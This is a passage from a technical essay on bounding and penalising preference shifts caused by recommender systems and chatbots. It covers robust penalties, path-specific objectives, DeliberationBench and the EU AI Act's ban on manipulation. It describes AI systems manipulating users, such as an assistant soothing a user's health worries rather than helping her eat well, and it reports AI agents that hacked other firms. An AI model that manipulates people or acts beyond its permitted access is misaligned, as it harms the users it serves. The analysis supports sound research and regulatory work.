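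This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations at the time did not push people towards more partisan videos than they would have chosen themselves. It doesn't show whether the platform changed their preferences, because bots don't have preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between a person's own viewing and the recommended path the user's "preference". But those people had already used YouTube, perhaps for years, and its earlier recommendations may have shaped what they later chose. Two people with the same history could also react differently to the moderate videos. One might become more moderate, while the other might just get more annoyed.

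An analysis of induced shifts depends on what a policy would show and how people would respond. A learned user model has to predict both, but this design uses bots to measure the first directly. To estimate the response, the analyst still needs a trial, a dynamics model or bounds.

### Recording more about users

Recording another variable is the easiest way to add data, but it usually narrows the range least. For example, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their use of AI chatbots outside the study. They repeated their analysis accounting for this use and report that their results held.

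This check had little to correct in comparisons between versions of the chatbot, because random assignment had already made the groups alike, apart from chance, in how much they used other chatbots before the trial. Adjusting for use during the trial could even introduce bias if the assigned version affected how often people turned to other chatbots.

The changes over the five days are harder to interpret. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, and by the end they found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI or seek friendship from it. The researchers attribute much of the change during the sessions to repeated exposure. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial did not randomise exposure. These results compare people with their own earlier answers, a baseline that Carroll and colleagues called very crude. Other possible causes of the changes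 include outside chatbot use, news about AI, conversations with friends, and answering the same questions every day. People who came to dislike the chatbot may also have dropped out, and the analysis excludes all dropouts.

If adjusting for outside use barely changes a result, outside use as measured probably explains little of it. The adjustment does not limit how much unrecorded causes could explain. To get a bound, the analyst has to assume how strong those causes are relative to outside use. If outside use explains almost nothing, even a large multiple of it gives a misleadingly narrow range. A group assigned to spend the same five days without a chatbot would have been far more informative.

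## How can a penalty on preference shifts allow for a wrong model?

A developer who wants a system to avoid shifting its users' preferences can train it to maximise engagement minus a penalty:

score = engagement − λ × estimated shift

The weight λ states how much engagement the developer would give up to avoid one unit of shift. The estimate comes from a dynamics model, which may be wrong. A *robust penalty* uses the largest shift over an *uncertainty set*, which is the collection of dynamics models that the developer is not willing to rule out:

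robust score = engagement − λ × largest shift over the uncertainty set

Suppose λ is 20. Policy X has engagement of 10 and a shift of 0.10 ± 0.05. Policy Y has engagement of 11 and a shift of 0.08 ± 0.15. On the point estimates, Y scores higher, 9.4 to 8.0, and it would score higher at any λ because it has more engagement and less shift. With the robust penalty, X scores higher, 7.0 to 6.4, because Y's shift could be as large as 0.23.

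### Average, tail or worst case

A developer can also choose a *tail-risk* penalty, which falls between these two and averages the shift over a stated share of the worst models. For the table, we assume that the models are spread evenly over each policy's range.

| Shift used in the penalty | Score of X | Score of Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 8.0 | 9.4 | Y |
| Average over the worst half | 7.5 | 7.9 | Y |
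| Average over the worst fifth | 7.2 | 7.0 | X |
| Worst model | 7.0 | 6.4 | X |

The choice changes when the penalty averages over the worst 30% of models. Both this average and the average over all models require a probability for each model, and nobody has a good way to assign one to a theory of how people's preferences develop. Using the worst case requires only deciding which models to include, but a single far-fetched model can then determine the result.

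A penalty on the average user's shift can miss harm to a minority, however cautiously it allows for a wrong model. If a feed shifts 5% of its users by one unit and the rest not at all, the average shift is 0.05, and at a λ of 20 the penalty is only 1 point. To prevent this, the developer would have to penalise the average shift among the most affected users.

### A penalty with no effect

The simplest wrong model assumes that preferences never change. The estimated shift is then always zero, so λ makes no difference. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a penalty on a consequence of changed preferences can fail in the same way.

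Their recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find harmful items elsewhere. Let p be the probability that the user accepts a suggestion, and let h be the probability that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. With a penalty on harm, the objective is

p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If preferences are fixed, h is a constant, so the best policy maximises p whatever the value of λ. But if each choice makes the user like similar items more, h depends on past recommendations, and λ can affect which policy is best.

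Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious repair can produce a policy arbitrarily far from the best one. The repair alternates between finding the best policy for the user's current preferences and recalculating the preferences that this policy would produce. It can fail because the first step ignores λ every time. Their own method calculates how a small change in the policy would alter the preferences that users eventually settle into.

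They tested it on films, using preferences inferred from real ratings and counting a film as harmful if a parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". For science fiction, the policy that treated preferences as fixed had an acceptance rate of 74.9% and led to a harmful choice 5.4% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 3.7% for the policy that accounted for change. For fantasy films, the alternating method did about as well as the new one, despite the theorem.

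The researchers assumed a rule for how films change preferences and gave their method that exact rule. The test therefore shows how much worse a method does when it ignores preference change, but not when it models the change wrongly.

### The worst case, one step at a time

A *robust Markov decision process* extends the worst-case penalty to decisions with many steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published influential versions in 2005. The worst-case calculation that Bruns-Smith applied to hidden confounding evaluates a given policy, but a robust Markov decision process can also be used to find the best one.

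For each state s, the method calculates

v(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + βv(s′)]

Here a is the system's action, s′ is the next state, and r is the score for this step. The discount factor β, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. The minimum is over every set of next-state probabilities P in the uncertainty set for that state and action.

For example, suppose that a neutral user's future is worth 0 and a committed user's is worth −5, after discounting. A one-sided item brings engagement of 1.05 and has an estimated 5% chance of making the user committed, but the chance could be as high as 9%. A mixed item brings engagement of 0.90 and has an estimated 3% chance, which could be as high as 4%. Under the estimated chances, the one-sided item is worth 0.80 and the mixed item 0.75. Under the highest chances, the one-sided item is worth 0.60 and the mixed item 0.70, so the robust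 policy shows the mixed item.

The developer repeats this step for every state until the values converge. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most β, so if β is 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it.

This works because the developer can find the worst case for each state and action separately. The usual assumption is that the true probabilities for one state and action place no limit on those for another. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), much of the theory and most applications have focused on uncertainty sets with this property. Without some such structure, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

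Factoring can make the answer much too cautious. In the earlier two-state chain, suppose the developer is unsure how changeable people are in general, so a single factor between 0.5 and 1.5 multiplies both the commitment rate and the return rate. On the one-sided feed, the committed share then settles at 71% whatever the factor is. A factored set allows the highest commitment rate to occur with the lowest return rate, or the reverse, so the share could settle anywhere from 45% to 88%. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets that link some states but still allow the step-by-step calculation.

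If a factored set has no gaps between the allowed probabilities, the best policy can depend on the current state alone. With other sets, a policy may do better by learning which model is true. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward, but nobody knows which. A policy that always behaves the same way in the same state can guarantee the reward only half the time, while one that remembers the first result gets it every time afterwards. A recommender could similarly learn how easily a user is influenced, but only by influencing the user.

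### The same error in both terms

An induced shift compares two policies, and a single true model governs both. The worst induced shift is therefore

max_P (E_P[θₜ | π] − E_P[θₜ | π₀])

with the same P in both terms. As in the two-state chain, subtracting separate worst cases would exaggerate the range.

The problem is worst when the two policies are similar. Suppose the new policy shows one-sided items 60% of the time and the baseline shows them 50% of the time. One-sided items make a neutral user committed with a probability of 0.05 ± 0.02, and mixed items with a probability of 0.03 ± 0.02. After one step, the true difference between the policies is one tenth of the difference between these probabilities, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Taking the worst case for each policy separately gives a range of −3.8 to 4.2 points. By the same method, the baseline policy could have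 shifted preferences by 4 points relative to itself.

Over many steps, the worst model is hard to find. The largest shift would need one-sided items to be persuasive for users on the new policy and unpersuasive for users on the baseline. But the same probability applies to both groups, so its worst value at each step depends on how many users each policy has brought to each state by that step. A separate calculation for each state can't take this into account.

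*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) studies the equivalent problem for rewards rather than preferences. It seeks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline across the models in the set, evaluating both policies under the same model, and proves that finding this policy is NP-hard. An induced preference shift has the same form because it is also a difference between two policies under one model.

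A developer with a few candidate policies could draw many models from the set, simulate both the candidate and the baseline in each, and record the largest difference. The true maximum may be larger, because the sample can miss the worst model. Measuring shifts from users' initial preferences would avoid the need to simulate a baseline, because initial preferences do not depend on the dynamics model, but they are a much cruder baseline.

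### How training finds the model's mistakes

A model whose errors average out to zero can still mislead a developer who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose that 100 policies would all truly score 8, and that the model's error for each is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that looks best will appear to score 10.5 on average, or 11.9 if there are 10,000 policies. Training searches through far more possibilities than that and favours feeds whose engagement the model overestimates or whose shift it underestimates.

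In simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), the learned model rated the unpenalised policy trained on it much too high but the penalised one slightly too low, so a policy may exploit a model's errors but does not always do so.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed log, handles model error by assuming that actions with little data behind them will turn out badly. This is called *pessimism*. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, each train several models on the same log. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the uncertainty of the models' predictions. MOReL ends the simulation with a low reward when the models' predictions differ too much. Both methods were tested on simulated robots, not on users.

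The penalty has to vary across policies. Subtracting the same safety margin from every policy's score would leave their ranking unchanged, so a margin protects against exploitation only if it is wider where the model's estimates are more uncertain.

A pessimistic policy favours actions with plenty of data, which are the ones the old system chose most often. If the old system pushed users towards one-sided content, the new policy may keep doing so because there is little data on mixed feeds. The developer can reduce this risk by applying the pessimism to the size of the preference shift as well as to engagement, and by collecting data on the baseline.

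Second, several models can give the same wrong answer. If they all use the same choice model, they may all infer the same preferences from the same clicks. Differences between them then show where data are scarce, but not whether the choice model is correct. A more useful set would include several choice models that fit the log about equally well.

### Where the uncertainty set comes from

A developer can build the set from data by allowing every rule within a certain distance of the estimated one. The distance should be large enough that the set contains the true rule with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Grand-Clément gives the resulting guarantee that, with at least that probability, the policy's true score is at least as high as its robust score.

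More data shrinks such a set but does not reduce hidden confounding. With 100,000 records, the range from sampling error alone around the chain's 5% commitment rate would be 4.9% to 5.1%, but a Γ of 2 still allows the earlier range of 3.75% to 7.5%.

Bruns-Smith shows how to turn Γ into an uncertainty set for a robust Markov decision process. The worst case can be chosen separately for each state, but not for each item shown in a state, because the probabilities of showing the different items must add up to 1. For example, if a hidden factor raises the chance of a one-sided item from 50% to 67%, it must lower the chance of a mixed item to 33%.

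Using this link can make a large difference. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the bound that ignored the link guaranteed that a new policy was no worse than the old one only when Γ was below 3. The bound that used the link guaranteed this at every value of Γ tested, up to 10. Both bounds still assume that hidden factors are newly drawn at each step.

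A set for preference shifts should combine these sources of error. For instance, with 100,000 records and a Γ of 2, the rate could be from about 3.6% to 7.7%. Even this range depends on the choice model to identify who became committed.

### Limiting influence or removing the incentive

Instead of a penalty, Kanwal and Tran propose a limit, which they call *bounded influence*. Let D(t) be the distance between users' expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline at time t. A policy is admissible only if

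Σₜ D(t) ≤ B and D(t) ≤ δ at every t

The budget B limits the total, and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but the second condition as written limits only the size of the gap. A system could move users by the full δ in the first step and keep them there. D also compares averages, so opposite changes in different users can cancel out.

Under a penalty, the system can still cause a large preference shift if the engagement it gains is valuable enough. A fixed limit on the shift prevents this, but it relies just as much on the dynamics model. In the two-state chain, the estimated shift after 20 steps was 16 points, which would satisfy a limit of 20 points. If the policy's commitment rate could be wrong by 0.02, the shift could be as large as 27 points. A robust version would require the shift to stay within the limit under every model in the uncertainty set. Kanwal and Tran do not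 specify such a set, the distance measure, the budget or the baseline, and they report no experiments.

Another approach removes the system's incentive to change preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) score each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under a default action. If showing political videos makes a user more interested in politics, the extra clicks that result don't add to the system's reward in training. The system can still respond to preferences that change for other reasons.

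In a toy task, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path and earns 1. If this second agent pushes the person in through a random action, it then takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. It slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. It did not stop the change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if unintended effects on preferences are unlikely to be harmful. The researchers call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

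If a system is scored against users' estimated default preferences, an error in the estimate may lead to poor recommendations, but the system still has no incentive to shift preferences, provided the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does. With a penalty, underestimating the shift leaves the system with an incentive to cause it.

The method still requires an estimate of what users would have wanted under the default. To get one, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop, or treating preferences as fixed at their starting point. They note that beyond a single step, even experiments cannot identify the required effects without further assumptions.

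A system without this incentive may also still change its users' preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that judges its actions by the preferences Derek would have had without it will encourage him to become a poet. He then has different preferences and is unhappy.

| Proposal | What it must know about how preferences develop | Tested on |
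|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the estimated shift | Their course under the new policy and the baseline | Simulated users |
| Penalty on the worst shift | A set of rules that contains the true one | Apparently nothing involving preferences |
| Bounded influence | Their course under the new policy and the baseline | No experiments |
| Path-specific objective | Their course under the default, and whether side effects are harmless | A toy task and a simulated recommender |
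| Harm penalty with changing preferences | How each choice changes later preferences | Real film ratings with an assumed rule of change |

None of these tests measured whether the preferences of real users changed.

### Caution, frozen preferences and false security

A robust penalty may rule out too many policies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined an objective that forbids any departure from how preferences would develop without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing. A worst-case penalty with a wide uncertainty set and a large λ would have a similar effect, since only a policy identical to the baseline is certain to cause no shift.

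The cautious choice, X, scores 1.4 points lower than Y if the point estimates are correct, while Y scores only 0.6 points lower than X if both worst cases hold. A developer who thinks the worst cases unlikely could reasonably prefer Y, or use a tail-risk penalty. Collecting random data on Y would be better still. If the margin around Y's shift fell from 0.15 to below 0.12 and the estimate stayed the same, Y would score higher than X even in the worst case.

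The penalty may also freeze users' preferences. If the baseline is what a person wanted at the start, it penalises growth and recovery as if they were harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user values today and then maximises it. If the user currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them. Uncertainty makes this worse, because there is little data on new kinds of helpful influence, so they receive a large penalty.

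A baseline that lets preferences develop naturally avoids part of the problem, but the system then gets no credit for improving on how they would have developed. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction. A human therapist might be a fairer comparison. A developer could also exempt changes the user has asked for from the penalty, such as losing interest in gambling, as long as the system did not prompt the request.

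People may also make the opposite mistake and trust a policy too much because it is called "robust". The guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set contains the truth. If X's true shift were 0.30 instead of at most 0.15, its score would be 4, below the guaranteed minimum of 7. A developer can report how the decision depends on the size of the set. In this example, X beats Y only if the margins of error are at least 70% as wide as stated. But if the set leaves out a relevant kind of error, slightly widening the margins it already includes may not help.

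Keeping a random group of users on the baseline policy partly checks the set of models. If their choices differ from those of other users by more than any model in the set predicts, the set is wrong. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the set is right, because the check tests only choices, not the preferences behind them.

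## When do bounds support a finding of manipulation?

Someone who accuses a platform of manipulating its users claims three things: the users' preferences changed, the system changed them, and it did so in a manipulative way. The choice model supplies the evidence for the first claim, and bounds address the second. Bounds provide almost no evidence for the third, because a feed could produce the same shift of 15 to 26 percentage points with good arguments or with forged videos.

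The third claim needs a standard, which can apply to the means, the incentive or the result. To judge the means, an auditor looks at what the system showed or told people, and asks whether it deceived them or exploited a weakness.

An auditor can judge the incentive from the training objective, without measuring any shift in preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for engagement, so changing what users want can increase their reward. However, a system with this incentive may never act on it.

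Results are harder to judge. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

The formal model can't settle such cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that a different story about the same states, actions and scores can make the influence look desirable. The model of Bob, who hated conspiracy theories until he believed them, could also describe a boy who hates piano lessons until he can play.

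### The baseline as a standard

An analyst who chooses a baseline also chooses part of the standard for finding manipulation. A shift of zero means only that the system had the same effect on people as the baseline would have.

Suppose a coin toss assigned the two feeds in the running example, so the feeds caused the difference between the shares of 40% and 20%. Suppose also that the platform randomly gave a third group a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and 35% of them became committed. A regulator allows shifts of up to 10 points.

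| Baseline | Committed under the baseline | Shift caused by the one-sided feed, points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0% | 40 | No |
| Mixed feed | 20% | 20 | No |
| Chronological feed | 35% | 5 | Yes |

The data are the same in every row. Comparing against a random recommender would probably produce a fourth answer. Even the chronological feed may not be neutral, because the platform may have suggested many of the accounts that users chose to follow.

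*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) requires anyone defining a causal audit measure to name the intervention, the outcome and the rule that turns the outcome into a number. For a preference shift, the auditor should also explain why the chosen baseline is fair.

### Deliberative polls as the baseline

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a baseline that many people might accept as legitimate. In these polls, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses policy proposals in small groups and questions competing experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. People who disagree about which way opinions should move can still agree that this process is fair. If chatbots move opinions in the same directions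 as the polls do, the researchers treat this as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable.

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six LLMs. Three quarters discussed their topic with the LLM, and the rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average. The LLMs' only special instruction in these discussions was not to reveal their names.

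About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the LLM had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so they include some random variation in how people answer.

Across the proposals, the average changes were positively associated with those in the polls, both for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel. The six LLMs had similar effects, although participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

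The polls and the LLM conversations differed, however, on polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the LLM conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but did not test this.

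They also raise several objections to their own standard. Experts have to select the briefing material, so no poll is free of bias. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. An LLM might influence people better than a poll would, for instance by giving them accurate information that the poll's participants lacked.

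An association across proposals also compares the pattern of changes, not their size. An LLM that moved people three times as far as deliberation did on every proposal would match the pattern perfectly. An LLM that lied to people might match it too, if its lies moved them in the same direction as deliberation did. The researchers accept that similar changes can come from different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The benchmark is therefore better suited to finding cases that need investigation than to clearing a system of manipulation.

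### Accusations and clearances use different ends of the range

Suppose the analyst has chosen the mixed feed as the baseline, but the platform did not assign the feeds at random. The evidence then gives a range of possible effects. This range supports an accusation that the feed caused a shift only if its lower bound is above zero, or above whatever threshold the accusation states. It supports a claim that the feed is safe only if its upper bound is below the largest shift the regulator will accept.

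The table applies a threshold of 10 points to three of the earlier ranges and to an invented one for another feed.

| Range, points | "It caused a shift" | "It caused a shift of more than 10 points" | "Its shift is below 10 points" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 26 (Γ = 1.2) | Supported | Supported | Ruled out |
| 8 to 33 (Γ = 1.5) | Supported | Undecided | Undecided |
| −13 to 47 (Γ = 3) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
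| −3 to 6 (another feed) | Undecided | Ruled out | Supported |

A more serious accusation also has a lower breakdown point. The claim that the feed caused some shift fails at a Γ of 2, but the claim that it caused a shift of more than 10 points fails at about 1.4.

When a range supports neither an accusation nor a clearance, the analyst should report that as the result. For the range from −13 to 47, a platform could truthfully say that the study found no proof of a shift, and a critic that the shift may be as large as 47 points, but both statements would mislead the public. A regulator should also avoid treating every undecided case as a clearance, because a platform could then avoid a finding of manipulation by keeping poorer logs.

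### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

A regulator may have to decide anyway. Suppose the range is −13 to 47 points and the regulator can order the platform to replace the one-sided feed with the mixed one. The regulator counts each point of commitment caused by the feed as one point of harm, and judges that the order would itself do 20 points of harm because many users find the one-sided feed more useful.

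A *worst-case* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Allowing the feed could lead to a loss of 47 points and the order leads to a loss of 20, so the regulator issues the order.

A *minimax-regret* rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If the true shift is 47, allowing the feed is 47 − 20 = 27 points worse than the order. If the true shift is −13, the feed reduces commitment, and the order is 20 + 13 = 33 points worse than allowing it. The regulator therefore allows the feed, since 27 is less than 33.

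If L and U are the ends of the range and c is the cost of the order, which lies between them, then

worst-case rule: issue the order if U > c

minimax-regret rule: issue the order if (L + U)/2 > c

The worst-case rule uses only the upper end of the range, while the regret rule uses the midpoint, which is 17 here. Greater uncertainty can also move the two rules' thresholds in opposite directions. With no limit on hidden confounding, the range is −40 to 60. The worst-case rule would then justify an order with a burden of up to 60 points rather than 47, but the regret rule would justify a burden of only up to 10 rather than 17.

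The regulator could also apply the order to only some users. Under the regret rule, the best share of users is (U − c)/(U − L), here 45%, which reduces the largest possible regret from 27 points to about 15. If the regulator picks those users at random, the order also serves as a trial that will narrow the range.

Neither rule depends on which values in the range are most plausible, and both require the regulator to make a political judgement about how to measure the order's drawbacks in the same units as the harm. An order issued under either rule is a precaution, so the regulator doesn't have to find that the feed changed anyone's preferences, let alone manipulated them.

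### Did the feed change this particular user?

A user who complains of manipulation wants to know about one person rather than an average. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that someone who had both the exposure and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the exposure.

Suppose again that a coin toss assigned the feeds. Of the 5,000 users on the one-sided feed, 2,000 became committed, and about 1,000 would have become committed on the mixed feed. If those 1,000 are all among the 2,000, the feed made the difference for half of the committed users. But the feed may have put some people off. If all 1,000 are among the users who stayed uncommitted, none of the 2,000 would have become committed without the feed. The probability therefore lies between 50% and 100%. In general, with no hidden confounding,

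probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the ratio of the two rates, here 2. If the feed never makes anyone less committed, the probability is exactly 50%. Any user whom the feed put off raises the probability for those who did become committed.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible, because that guarantees a probability above 50%. They call the rule conservative because the true probability may be higher. The feed just misses the threshold, and allowing for sampling error lowers the guaranteed minimum probability to about 47%. If the feeds were not randomised, that minimum falls to 25% at a Γ of 1.5 and to zero at a Γ of 2.

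More information about users can raise the minimum, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the users are new, and 70% of them become committed on the one-sided feed and 10% on the mixed one. Among established users, the shares are 10% and 30%. The overall shares are still 40% and 20%, but now at least 1,500 of the 2,000 committed users became committed because of the feed, so the minimum is 75%. The minimum is 86% for a new user and zero for an established one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such bounds with partial knowledge of what causes what.

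Combining a trial with ordinary records can help even more. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a drug raises the death rate in a trial only from 14 to 16 per 1,000. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 people who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the drug caused both deaths among its users. The ratio from the trial alone would have suggested only a 12.5% probability that the drug caused a given user's death. A platform could combine a trial with its ordinary logs, as long as both cover the same kind of users.

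An uncommitted user of the mixed feed might instead ask whether the one-sided feed would change them. With the randomised figures, the probability that it would is between 25% and 50%. This range applies to a future choice only if the user's susceptibility stays the same in the meantime. Tian and Pearl consider that assumption reasonable for many medical traits but less so in economic settings, where people's circumstances change quickly. Political preferences before an election are probably closer to the economic case.

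### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold for the prohibition to apply.

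| Condition | What a bound could contribute |
|---|---|
| Someone markets the AI system, puts it into service or uses it | Nothing |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Nothing directly |
| The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Evidence on whether people would have decided differently |
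| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Evidence on how much harm the system caused, if the study measured harm |

The second condition sets a standard for the means of influence and doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, or because such techniques received better human feedback.

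Bounds are most useful for the third condition, because asking whether people would otherwise have decided differently is like asking what users would have wanted on another feed. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets, so the induced shift is a suitable measure. Where manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider specific individuals, and the probability of necessity is more suitable. But even a lower bound well above zero would not show that the feed impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because lawful persuasion, which the Commission places outside the ban, can also change minds.

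The causal test is in some ways easier to meet than the standard of proof used so far. Although the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, it asks only for a "plausible" causal link. The distortion need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely or that the system is capable of causing it. The Commission takes this approach from consumer law, which does not require proof that a practice affected a certain percentage of consumers. An authority could therefore act even when the range includes zero, if it had other evidence. A high upper bound alone should not count as such evidence, because poor data can produce one for a harmless system.

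Sensitivity analysis could also help a company defend itself. The Commission excludes changes in behaviour caused by outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life. A low breakdown point would support a defence based on such factors.

The fourth condition concerns the result, mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, so a stronger political preference would probably not meet it on its own. A companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, one of the Commission's examples, is closer to what the ban covers. To bound the harm from such an app, researchers would have to measure dependence or distress instead of preferences.

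The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks covered by the new rules, as McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

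The first prominent case testing the EU's AI Act concerns hacking, so it is unlikely to show how much evidence an authority would need to find that a system had manipulated its users. In October 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

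The legal test may also change. The guidelines' interpretation of "material distortion" draws on the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing that directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If the EU adopts it, the Commission may have to revise this part of its guidelines.
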